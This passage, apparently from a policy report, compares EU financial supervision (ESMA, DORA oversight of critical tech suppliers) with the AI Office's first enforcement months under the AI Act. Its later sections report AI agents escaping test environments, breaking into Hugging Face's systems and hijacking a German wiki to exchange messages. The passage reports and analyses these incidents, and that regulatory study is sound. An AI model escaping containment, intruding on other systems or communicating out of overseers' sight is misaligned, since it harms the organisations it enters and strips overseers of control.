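ESMA has used its powers against the largest agencies. In 2019 it fined Fitch companies about €5.1 million over conflicts of interest involving a shareholder who also sat on the boards of companies that Fitch rated. In 2021 it fined Moody's companies €3.7 million, also over conflicts of interest. These are small sums for such firms. ESMA's penalties can also be appealed. In 2018 it fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing ratings without registration, but a board of appeal found that the banks had not been negligent, and ESMA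 dropped the fines.

A 2015 report by the European Court of Auditors found this supervision well established but not yet fully effective. ESMA had built a working system in a short time, but the auditors saw gaps in how it identified and investigated risks. ESMA can check whether an agency follows its own procedures and manages conflicts of interest, but the law forbids it to interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them.

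Supporters of the Commission's proposal can fairly say that ESMA knows how to supervise a small group of specialised firms across borders. Its record is less informative about whether it could have supervised every crypto firm in the EU. The record also does not show how much stricter ESMA is than national authorities, because no country supervised rating agencies for long enough to allow a comparison.

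### One AI authority or fifteen

National AI authorities are at a much earlier stage. Marcelin counted eight countries on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, but that number may understate progress, because a government can choose its authorities before it notifies the Commission of a contact point.

The EU will have far more authorities than member countries. Denmark named three and Ireland fifteen. If every country named nine, the average of those two, the EU would have more than 240, although two small countries are a poor basis for an estimate. Ireland's list includes its central bank, its data protection authority, the regulator for medicines and medical devices, and the office that inspects ships. Ireland planned a new national office to coordinate them.

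Poland's government instead chose to create one new authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, which includes representatives of existing regulators. Companies would know whom to ask, and the country's few public-sector AI specialists could work in the same place. The start-up's agent, which makes similar mistakes at a bank and a hospital, would be easier to investigate if both complaints reached the same office. But a new authority needs time to recruit, and at first it will know much less about lending than a banking supervisor does.

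When there are fifteen authorities, each knows its own industry, but somebody has to decide whether a complaint about a hospital's staffing software belongs to the health regulator, the labour inspectorate or the data protection authority. Small authorities may also each need an AI specialist they would use only a few times a year.

In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch inspectorate for digital infrastructure advised their government to build AI supervision on the existing supervisors of each industry, with the two of them coordinating the work. They stressed that the authorities would have to cooperate closely, that the government needed to decide quickly, and that supervision would require enough money and staff.

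The crypto supervisors' experience suggests this warning was justified. The AMF, FMA and Consob complained that coordination took considerable resources, even though MiCA normally involves only a few financial authorities in each country. Those authorities had also worked together through ESMA and its predecessor for more than twenty years. Many of the AI authorities have never dealt with one another, and a ship inspector in one country may have little in common with a data protection lawyer in another.

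### Can an AI company choose a lenient authority?

An AI company cannot choose its supervisor by choosing where to base itself, as a crypto firm can, because no home authority grants it access to the other countries. For example, if a software firm moves to a country with a passive authority, the French authority can still act against its credit-scoring system in France.

The effects of a lenient authority therefore fall in a different place. A careless crypto licence puts customers in 26 other countries at risk. A market surveillance authority that never checks anything mainly fails people in its own country, who can at least complain to their own government. (For systems that the AI Office supervises exclusively, the company has no national authority to choose.)

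The arrangement creates a different temptation, to wait for another authority to act. Suppose a recruitment system is on sale in 20 countries and investigating it would take three specialists half a year. One authority would do all the work, while all 20 countries would benefit from a correction, so each authority can hope that another will investigate. A crypto firm's home authority at least knows that it is responsible.

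AI companies still have some choices, including which regulatory sandbox to join. A sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests a new system under an authority's guidance. Afterwards the company can get a report on its work there, which authorities and testing bodies elsewhere must take positively into account. Participants who follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith also avoid fines under the AI Act for what they do in the sandbox. A company could look for a sandbox where the authority asks few difficult questions. However, the report is much weaker than a licence, because another authority can still examine the finished product.

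Few systems need an outside assessment, and most of those are biometric systems or AI in regulated products. Their providers can choose any testing body approved for that kind of system, in any member state, and the result counts throughout the EU. If one body becomes known as easy to satisfy, this starts to resemble crypto licensing, with the notifying authority that approved the body in the MFSA's position.

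Fines could also matter somewhat, because member states set their own detailed rules on penalties within the Act's limits. When an authority calculates a fine, it must consider whether another authority has already fined the company for the same infringement. A small fine in one country could therefore reduce a later one elsewhere, although a company has little control over which authority investigates first.

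The choice of country matters much less for most AI systems than for a crypto firm. If one national authority accepts a recruitment tool's test results and another finds them inadequate, the provider has to satisfy the stricter authority or leave its market.

### The tools available under the AI Act

The AI Act has versions of the advisory tools, but it lacks most of the stronger ones.

| Tool | In financial supervision | Under the AI Act |
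|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | ESMA and the Commission publish them | The Commission publishes them and runs a help desk |
| Guidelines | National authorities comply or explain | The Commission issues guidelines, but authorities need not report whether they follow them |
| Discussion of cases | Standing committees of national supervisors | A subgroup of the AI Board for market surveillance authorities |
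| Peer review | ESMA can review authorities and publish ratings | Only for authorities that volunteer, under general product law |
| College of supervisors | For many cross-border groups | None, but authorities can propose joint investigations |
| Binding mediation | Where the relevant financial law provides for it | None, but the Commission can settle objections to a national restriction |
| Breach-of-law procedure | The three European agencies can investigate an authority | None; the Commission can take the member state to court |

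The AI authorities have some help that crypto supervisors lacked. Member states can call on the scientific panel's experts, and the Act provides for EU testing facilities that can advise national authorities. Providers must also register most listed high-risk systems in an EU database before selling them, so an authority can see what is on the market without waiting for a complaint. This could matter a lot to a country with two or three AI specialists.

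In a case like Malta's, the lack of a comply-or-explain rule in AI oversight is probably a smaller problem than the voluntary peer reviews, because authorities seldom announce that they intend to ignore guidelines. ESMA learned how the MFSA had handled the licence because it could examine the authority's work in detail. An AI authority that has never opened an investigation can decline to be reviewed.

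## Technology suppliers to banks under the Digital Operational Resilience Act

Banks depend on many non-financial companies, such as the cloud providers that rent them computing power and storage. Many banks use the same few providers, so a failure at one could interrupt payments and trading in several countries at once, which would be a systemic risk in the financial sense.

Financial supervisors used to have little authority over banks' technology suppliers, though they could question each bank about its contract with a supplier. Banks were often in a weak position too, because a company that sells the same standard service to thousands of customers has little reason to rewrite its terms for one of them. Some banks found it hard to use even the audit rights in their contracts.

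The EU responded with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* reproduces the part on suppliers. A bank remains fully responsible for the technology it buys. It must examine a supplier before signing, obtain rights of access and inspection for important services, and have a tested plan for leaving. The three European Supervisory Authorities (the EBA, ESMA and EIOPA) can now also oversee the most important suppliers directly.

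### How a supplier becomes critical

Every financial firm has to keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support critical or important functions, such as processing payments. The three authorities started from these registers when they chose the first suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA requires them to consider four criteria together:

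- how badly a large-scale failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number of firms it serves and the size of their assets
- how many systemically important banks and other institutions rely on it
- how far financial firms need it for critical or important functions, including indirectly through a subcontractor
- how hard it would be to replace, because there are few alternatives or because moving to one would be expensive or risky

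Indirect reliance matters a lot for AI because banks often get models inside other companies' software. The bank's contract is with the software firm, so the authorities have to trace the supply chain to find the model's developer. If a bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the authorities may not identify the developer at all, since it probably provides no service as DORA defines the term.

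A supplier has six weeks to respond to the authorities' assessment. It can also apply to be designated as critical, and the authorities must then decide within six months. DORA exempts suppliers that serve only their own financial group, and those that work in one member state for financial firms active only there. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of its designation, or financial firms have to stop using it.

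Each critical supplier's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the group of customers with the most total assets. If a cloud provider serves banks with €10 trillion of assets and insurers with €3 trillion, the EBA takes the role. Banks have large balance sheets, so this rule probably favours the EBA for most suppliers that serve several industries.

### Inspections, recommendations and penalties

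The Lead Overseer checks whether the supplier manages the risks that its technology poses to financial firms. The review covers security, continuity, service quality, system testing, and whether customers can take their data elsewhere. The Lead Overseer can demand documents, summon the supplier's representatives, enter its premises and seal its records.

A joint examination team assists with this work, much as joint supervisory teams do at the ECB. Each team combines staff from the three authorities and from the supervisors of the supplier's financial customers, so some of the people who inspect a cloud provider know what the banks use it for. Suppliers pay for the oversight through fees proportional to their turnover.

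Regulators can inspect a supplier outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object. This seriously limits oversight when the engineers and test records are in California. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though some of the designated companies are EU subsidiaries.

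If a supplier withholds information or refuses an inspection, the Lead Overseer must impose a daily penalty after at least 30 days. The penalty can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and last up to six months. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so it would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is roughly 0.5% of its annual turnover, whereas the AI Office can fine a model provider up to 3%.

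After an investigation, the Lead Overseer can issue recommendations, for instance on how the supplier rolls out updates or whether it should use a particular subcontractor. The penalty does not apply to these recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say it will follow them or explain why it will not. If its explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer normally names the company publicly.

Any further pressure has to come through the supplier's customers. National supervisors (or the ECB, for the largest banks) inform financial firms of the risks the Lead Overseer has found. If a bank does not deal with them, its supervisor can, as a last resort, order it to suspend its use of the service or end the contract. If everyone takes the full time DORA allows, this order comes roughly seven months after the investigation ends: three months for the recommendations, 60 days for the supplier's reply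 and 60 days for the bank to change its arrangements. The supervisor must then give the bank enough time to move.

Supervisors seem very unlikely to order banks to leave one of the big cloud providers. They must first consider whether leaving would itself disrupt the bank, and the authorities will have designated the provider partly because banks could not easily replace it. The threat of such an order is more credible for AI models, since a bank whose software can work with several models may be able to switch in weeks. But a developer that banks can replace so easily is also less likely to meet the criteria for designation.

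National supervisors could also reach different decisions about the same supplier. The Lead Overseer can then send them an opinion, which is neither binding nor public. But national supervisors have less reason to protect a supplier than the EBA's board had to protect the Danish and Estonian supervisors, because they are not judging fellow supervisors.

### Nineteen suppliers and no specialist AI developer

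On 18 November 2025 the authorities published their first list, with 19 suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also names Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. The authorities must update the list every year, but they do not appear to have published a second one by early December 2026.

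Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop general-purpose models and also host other companies' models. Under DORA, supervisors assess a corporate group's services as a whole, so a Lead Overseer can probably examine how Google provides its Gemini models to banks. OpenAI and Anthropic, which specialise in models, are not on DORA's list of critical providers, although banks can access their models through cloud providers that are on it.

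Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. If a developer applied this month, the authorities would have until about June 2027 to decide.

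An AI developer might well volunteer for European oversight. Banks have to examine their important suppliers, so a developer with hundreds of financial customers could otherwise face hundreds of separate audits. It could also tell cautious banks that a European authority oversees it, though this might reassure them more than a few inspections justify.

### What is known about dependence on a few models

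The ECB has become more worried about this dependence. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". A study in the same issue looked at how banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. It found that using the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The study called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

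The available figures show how much harm outside suppliers can cause, but little about AI models in particular. Third parties caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In another November study, the ECB found that they caused about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of the major incidents.

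In 2024 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority came closer to measuring dependence on models when they surveyed financial firms about the outside companies they used for AI. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73% of the cloud providers named. By this measure the supply of models was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services, but the survey is two years old, and banks use far more generative AI now.

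In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, found that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked complete and comparable data. DORA's registers should eventually help the EU collect such data, provided that banks record which model is inside the software they buy.

Using models from several developers protects a bank less if those developers rent computers from the same cloud provider, as they often do. The ECB advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies together and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

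Concentration also has advantages. The ECB noted that large suppliers may get early access to the most advanced AI models and have the expertise to defend their customers with them. A small bank that ran all its own technology would probably be easier to attack. The ECB also noted that no cyber incident has yet become systemic in the euro area's banking system. But when a large supplier fails, many banks fail with it, and past incidents at single banks are a poor guide to how bad that would be.

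### An update that misjudges fraud alerts

Suppose fifty banks in twelve countries use fraud software from three different firms. All three programs send alerts about suspicious payments to the same general-purpose model, which separates the urgent alerts from the harmless ones. The authorities have designated the cloud provider that hosts the model, but not the model's developer. The developer then updates the model, and it starts to dismiss many alerts about small transfers to newly opened accounts.

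In this case the model still answers every request on time, but each bank misses more fraud than usual. Banks would notice a cloud outage within minutes, whereas the first signs of this fault may be customers' complaints a few weeks later. A bank might then look for the fault in its own data or in the software firm's program.

If an AI model that a bank uses to detect fraud performed poorly, the bank's own supervisor would probably hear about it first. Banks must report major technology incidents, but DORA defines an incident as something that compromises the security of a firm's systems, and a bank could argue that a model's poor performance does not. The AI Act would not require a report either, because its duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring but expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

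National supervisors forward reports of major incidents to the EBA, so if enough banks do report, it is well placed to see a pattern that a supervisor with only three of the 50 affected banks may miss. However, the banks might blame three different software firms, and somebody would have to check the registers to find out what the programs have in common.

The cloud provider's Lead Overseer could learn of the problem from the banks' supervisors, because DORA requires the two sides to exchange relevant information about critical suppliers in a timely manner (text on Hannes Snellman's site). This is better than the AI Act's rule on the ECB, under which information mainly flows one way.

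The AI Office might be the last to learn of the missed fraud. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to it, but the AI Act limits that term to grave consequences, such as deaths or serious harm to property. The missed fraud might be serious enough in total to qualify, but the developer would first have to find out how much there was. A software firm that suspected the model was at fault could also complain through the Commission's channel.

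Once they knew, the authorities could do the following.

| Authority | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank's supervisor | Tell the bank to return to the older version of the model, recheck dismissed alerts or stop using the software | Act for banks under other supervisors, or make the developer repair the model |
| Lead Overseer of the cloud provider | Demand the provider's records and recommend that it give customers longer notice of updates | Demand the developer's test results |
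| Lead Overseer of the developer, if the authorities had designated it | Inspect how the developer tests updates and recommend that it include fraud alerts in the tests | Penalise the developer for rejecting the recommendation |
| AI Office | Demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model | Order a repair, unless the developer has breached a duty or the model poses a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it |

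The bank's supervisor could act within days. Recommendations would take months and would mainly help prevent the next faulty update. The AI Office has the strongest powers over the developer but, as with the maternity-benefit error, may have no legal grounds to use them.

The developer would probably withdraw the update as soon as somebody showed it the pattern, since it has no interest in helping fraudsters. An authority could therefore help most by connecting the fifty cases quickly and calling the developer, but no authority clearly has this task. DORA does not give the AI Office its own seat on the Oversight Forum, where the national supervisors and the three European authorities discuss critical suppliers. The Commission has an observer there, though, and the warning might reach the AI Office that way.

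### Hospitals, power grids and railways

The same update might also affect a hospital that uses the model to sort patients' messages or a grid operator that uses it to sort fault reports. Health, energy and transport depend on a few technology companies much as banks do, and DORA is an obvious scheme to copy in those sectors.

The best argument for copying the Act's approach is that a single hospital has very little influence over a large AI developer. An authority acting for all hospitals would have much more, and it could recruit specialists whom no single hospital could afford. The AI Office knows who develops the models but has no list of the hospitals and railways that depend on each one. Registers would provide that list and show whom to warn if a model went wrong.

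Existing law covers only part of the problem. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, applies to energy, transport, health and cloud providers, but it mainly concerns the security of networks and systems, and a secure model can still give a nurse bad advice.

An authority in another sector would have less power over suppliers than a banking supervisor has. Suppliers have reason to follow DORA's recommendations because every bank has a supervisor that can tell it to stop using a service. Hospitals have no comparable supervisor at EU level, and in many countries the state runs them, so a health ministry would be ordering its own hospitals to stop. Aviation is better placed because the EU's aviation safety agency already certifies aircraft directly. In energy, the EU agency mainly coordinates national regulators.

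DORA's oversight of the first suppliers also began only around the end of 2025, so it is too early to tell whether they follow recommendations that cost them money. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025) noted in their guide to the oversight that they might revise it with experience. In DORA's preamble, the legislators warn against treating the scheme as a model for supervising other areas of finance. The warning covers only finance, but it suggests that the legislators saw the scheme as an exception.

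If every sector copied DORA separately, one developer could face several overseers, each with its own annual plan and its own recommendations about the same update. Those recommendations might conflict, because banks would like months of notice before a model changes, while a hospital needs a dangerous error corrected the same day.

DORA already has a weak version of this problem. The Lead Overseer should try to avoid disrupting customers outside finance, but it relies on the supplier, which has 30 days to describe how a proposed recommendation would affect, say, hospitals on the same cloud. The hospitals have no formal say, and the supplier may exaggerate the disruption if it dislikes the recommendation.

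The rules for customers are therefore the part most worth copying. Each sector's regulator could require registers, incident reports and plans for doing without a supplier, because a health authority knows much better than the EBA how long a hospital can manage without a particular tool. Separate inspections of the developer make less sense, since every regulator would be examining the same model and tests. Within finance, legislators gave each supplier a single Lead Overseer because they feared that audits by many authorities would burden suppliers and leave no supervisor with a complete picture. The same problems would arise if the regulators of a bank, a hospital and a railway each inspected a model that all three used.

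## The AI Office's first months of enforcement, August to December 2026

If a bank, a hospital and a railway all use the same faulty model, only the AI Office can act against the model's developer under the AI Act. Until August 2026, the Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had pointed out that companies would have to answer the Office's questions and give it access to their models only from that month.

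In July 2026, the month before enforcement began, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. The AI Office had to establish what had happened and whether the Act covered such tests.

### Powers over model providers

The Commission's main powers come from four articles of the AI Act, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, on the Chinese business news site Yicai. It can request documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order its provider to correct it or take it off the market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101).

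A request for information is the mildest step. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not replying, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission does not first have to show that anything is wrong with the model.

Evaluations go much further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers began, lets evaluators test the model from outside, as a customer would, and also demand the source code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and access to the computers that run it. They can have as much access as the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company does not learn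 which tests its model faces. On paper, the AI Office has almost the fullest access possible, whereas in 2011 the EBA could not look at any of the loan files behind the stress tests.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must have prima facie evidence of a breach (evidence that looks sufficient at first sight). This power is the closest counterpart to the British FSA's action of 3 October 2008, which in effect froze the assets of Landsbanki's London branch.

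To fine a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The company's outside lawyers and experts can see the evidence under confidentiality terms. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

The Commission can request information and evaluate models before it opens proceedings, so officials may already have been looking into a case for some time when they open them. Opening proceedings does not mean that they have found a breach.

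### Inspections and daily penalties for AI systems

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over the AI systems it supervises directly. These powers resemble its powers over models but add inspections and daily penalties.

| | Providers of models | Providers of AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Requests (Article 91) | A simple request, which the company may decline, or a binding decision (Article 75a) |
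| Examination | Access to the model, its weights and its source code (Article 92) | Access to the system, and inspections of premises in the EU (Article 75a) |
| Commitments | The Commission can make them binding (Article 93) | The AI Office can make them binding (Article 75b) |
| Penalties | Fines (Article 101) | Fines and daily penalties (Article 75c) |

During an inspection, officials can ask staff for explanations on the spot. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require permission from a judge, who can check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary. Officials can enter only premises in the EU.

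Commitments can save time if a company is willing to fix its system. The company proposes measures, and the AI Office makes them binding and closes the case. The Office can reopen the case if the company has broken its commitments or supplied incomplete information. It must publish these decisions and name the companies.

Daily penalties put pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day and could pay up to €2.7 million for each day of delay. Relative to turnover, this limit is five times the one for banks' technology suppliers under DORA.

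These powers are probably of little use against an agent that escapes from a test. The AI Office uses them to enforce the duties on AI systems, which are mainly the bans and the transparency rules until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. If an agent breaks into another company's network, the break-in may well violate neither. In that case, the AI Office has to use its powers over models, which do not expressly include a right to search offices.

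### From a blog post to a planned investigation

Brando Benifei, who had been one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, 高 reported. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its powers, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

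The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, but he writes that the requests showed it now expected providers to have their documentation ready, to have appointed a representative, and to have signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of the most advanced models got additional questions about their duties on systemic risk, as the AI Act defines the term.

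Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions.

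By October the escaped agents had become the main issue. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said the Office was asking developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models on 9 October, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. A few days later, Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) reported the EU's concern that fierce global competition leaves companies too little time and money for testing.

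On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings.

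If the AI Office opens them this month, about five months will have passed since the first disclosure. The EBA took about as long to open its investigation of the Danish and Estonian supervisors after the Commission asked for one. The AI Office has a better excuse, because it could not compel anyone to answer until August. But the events at Danske's branch were already years old when the EBA opened its investigation, whereas an AI developer may release several new models in five months.

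The date of the incidents could also cause a legal problem. They happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines under Article 101. The duties had already applied for a year, so the companies can hardly say they did not know the rules, but they could still argue that the Commission cannot fine them for something they did in July. Some members of the EBA's board raised a similar objection in the Danske case, where the rules had changed since the events.

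### Who had to report to whom

Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities only "as appropriate". Article 75(1a) covers incidents with high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises itself. An organisation that an AI agent breaks into has no duty under the AI Act to report the break-in, although cybersecurity or data protection law may require it to tell other authorities.

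In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, discovered the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and published an account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Without a report from OpenAI, the AI Office would have had little reason during those five days to think that the matter concerned it. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the AI Act. Whether Benifei's complaint was fair therefore depends on whether OpenAI sent that notice before or after it published its blog post.

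The timing of another report is also uncertain. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He said that such reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. If OpenAI filed the report only in September, it would find it hard to argue that it had done so without undue delay.

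A company might also reply that it had nothing to report. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" must have grave consequences, and an intrusion that the victim quickly contains may have none. The AI Office would then not learn about near misses, which supervisors in other fields value because they reveal a weakness before it harms anyone.

Even when a report is prompt, it comes from the company that caused the incident. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that almost everything the public knows about the breach comes from OpenAI. The Danish FSA similarly relied on Danske's own description of its controls. The AI Office is somewhat better off, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and could give its own account.

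The Office has also opened channels for complaints and reports that do not depend on the developer's management. Members of the public can complain about the AI systems it supervises, and companies that build on a model can complain about the model's provider. Employees and others who work with a provider can now report breaches to the Office directly and in confidence. By contrast, the whistleblower at Danske alerted headquarters, and the bank told nobody outside.

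It is less clear whether national authorities or financial supervisors learned of the incidents other than from the news, and neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have said. A banking supervisor would have had good reason to ask for details, because banks have begun to let agents work in their systems, and an agent that leaves a test environment might also exceed its permissions at a bank. DORA would not have provided those details, because it requires banks to report major incidents in their own systems and this one happened at the developer. In October the Commission itself still wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU, according to Stanciuc.

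The AI Office could brief financial supervisors informally, for instance through the AI Board's subgroup on financial services. However, Article 75a restricts its inspection powers by allowing it to use the information it collects about AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. It must share its outside experts' findings with the relevant national authorities, but a banking supervisor that learned of a security weakness this way might not be able to use the finding under banking law, for example to make a bank hold more capital.

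### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The lawyers Constantin cites also thought that the exemption places such testing outside the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

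The exemption has a sensible purpose. A university or start-up should be able to try out an idea without first writing the documentation for a finished product, just as a toy manufacturer does not need to show that every prototype is safe. But unlike a toy prototype, an AI model could get out of the lab by itself while it is still being developed.

One objection to this reading is that a model can be tested while it is on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the OpenAI incident, was already available in Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance argues that OpenAI therefore had to secure it and report serious incidents. The argument is convincing for Sol, because a provider could otherwise avoid its duties by describing any use of a released model as a test. It does not apply to a model that no customer can use yet.

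To supervise unreleased models, the Commission could rely on the wording of Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. It would be odd for legislators to mention development in a duty that never applied to it. Providers must also notify the Commission of such models while still developing them. But a court could reconcile the two articles by holding that the duty covers risks from development but becomes enforceable only once the model is on the market. In that case, a model that a company uses internally and never sells might never be supervised.

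A third, weaker argument is that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that has entered another company's network is in the real world. The AI Act uses that expression for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, with rules on consent and supervision, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether the company had considered that an agent might get out and had taken reasonable steps to contain it, and would not have to prove that the intrusion itself violated the AI Act. Bank supervisors often work this way. They can act against a bank for weak controls even if it has not lost any money.

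Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This is the Commission's position, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision if a company challenged a fine. In any case, banking supervision is very different. A bank supervisor is responsible for the whole bank, including a trading program that no customer has seen, because a failed experiment, like a bad loan, can bring down the bank.

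### Thirty-six evaluators

At the end of July, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reported that the whole AI Office had 140 staff earlier in the year, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The Office also needs staff to handle copyright, advise companies, coordinate national authorities and, now, supervise AI systems.

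Financial supervisors are much larger than the AI Office. The ECB planned roughly 1,000 posts for banking supervision when it began supervising the large banks directly in 2014. In 2026 it expects to spend €677 million of fee income on supervising the largest banks, or about €6 million for each of the 111 it supervised directly in 2023. ESMA has about 400 staff, based on an estimate that 400 more would roughly double its size, and it collects fees from the few kinds of firm it supervises directly.

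The AI Office's budget must be far smaller than the ECB's budget for supervising banks. If each of the Office's 140 staff cost €150,000 a year, including offices and computers, the total would be €21 million, about what the ECB spends on supervising three or four large banks.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because there are far fewer leading AI developers than large banks. If the evaluation unit's staff were divided among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, there would be about seven people for each company. In 2011, the EBA had 15 people to review the results of 91 banks. But a bank's accounts follow standard rules, and supervisors have decades of experience in reading them. Evaluators of AI models often have to invent their own tests, and they compete for staff with the companies whose models they test.

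Outsiders can make up for some of the shortage. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, including members of its 60-member scientific panel, whom it can choose without a further selection procedure. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may exclude many of the best candidates, because few people can test a frontier model well without having worked with a company that makes one. Most panel members work in academia and cannot replace permanent staff.

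Critics of the Commission think enforcement is too slow and underfunded, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The European Parliament and Council seem to have shared the concern. In July 2026 they added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise to do its work "within reasonable timeframes". Neither passage sets a figure, so the amount still depends on the EU's budget negotiations.

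The AI Office can recover costs from providers of AI systems that break the rules, but this income is uncertain and arrives late, because the Office must first pay for an investigation and then find a breach. The ECB, by contrast, charges every bank each year, even those that have done nothing wrong. Larger fines would not help fund the AI Office either, because fines on providers of AI systems go into the EU's general budget.

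## How far the comparison with finance holds, and the reforms proposed

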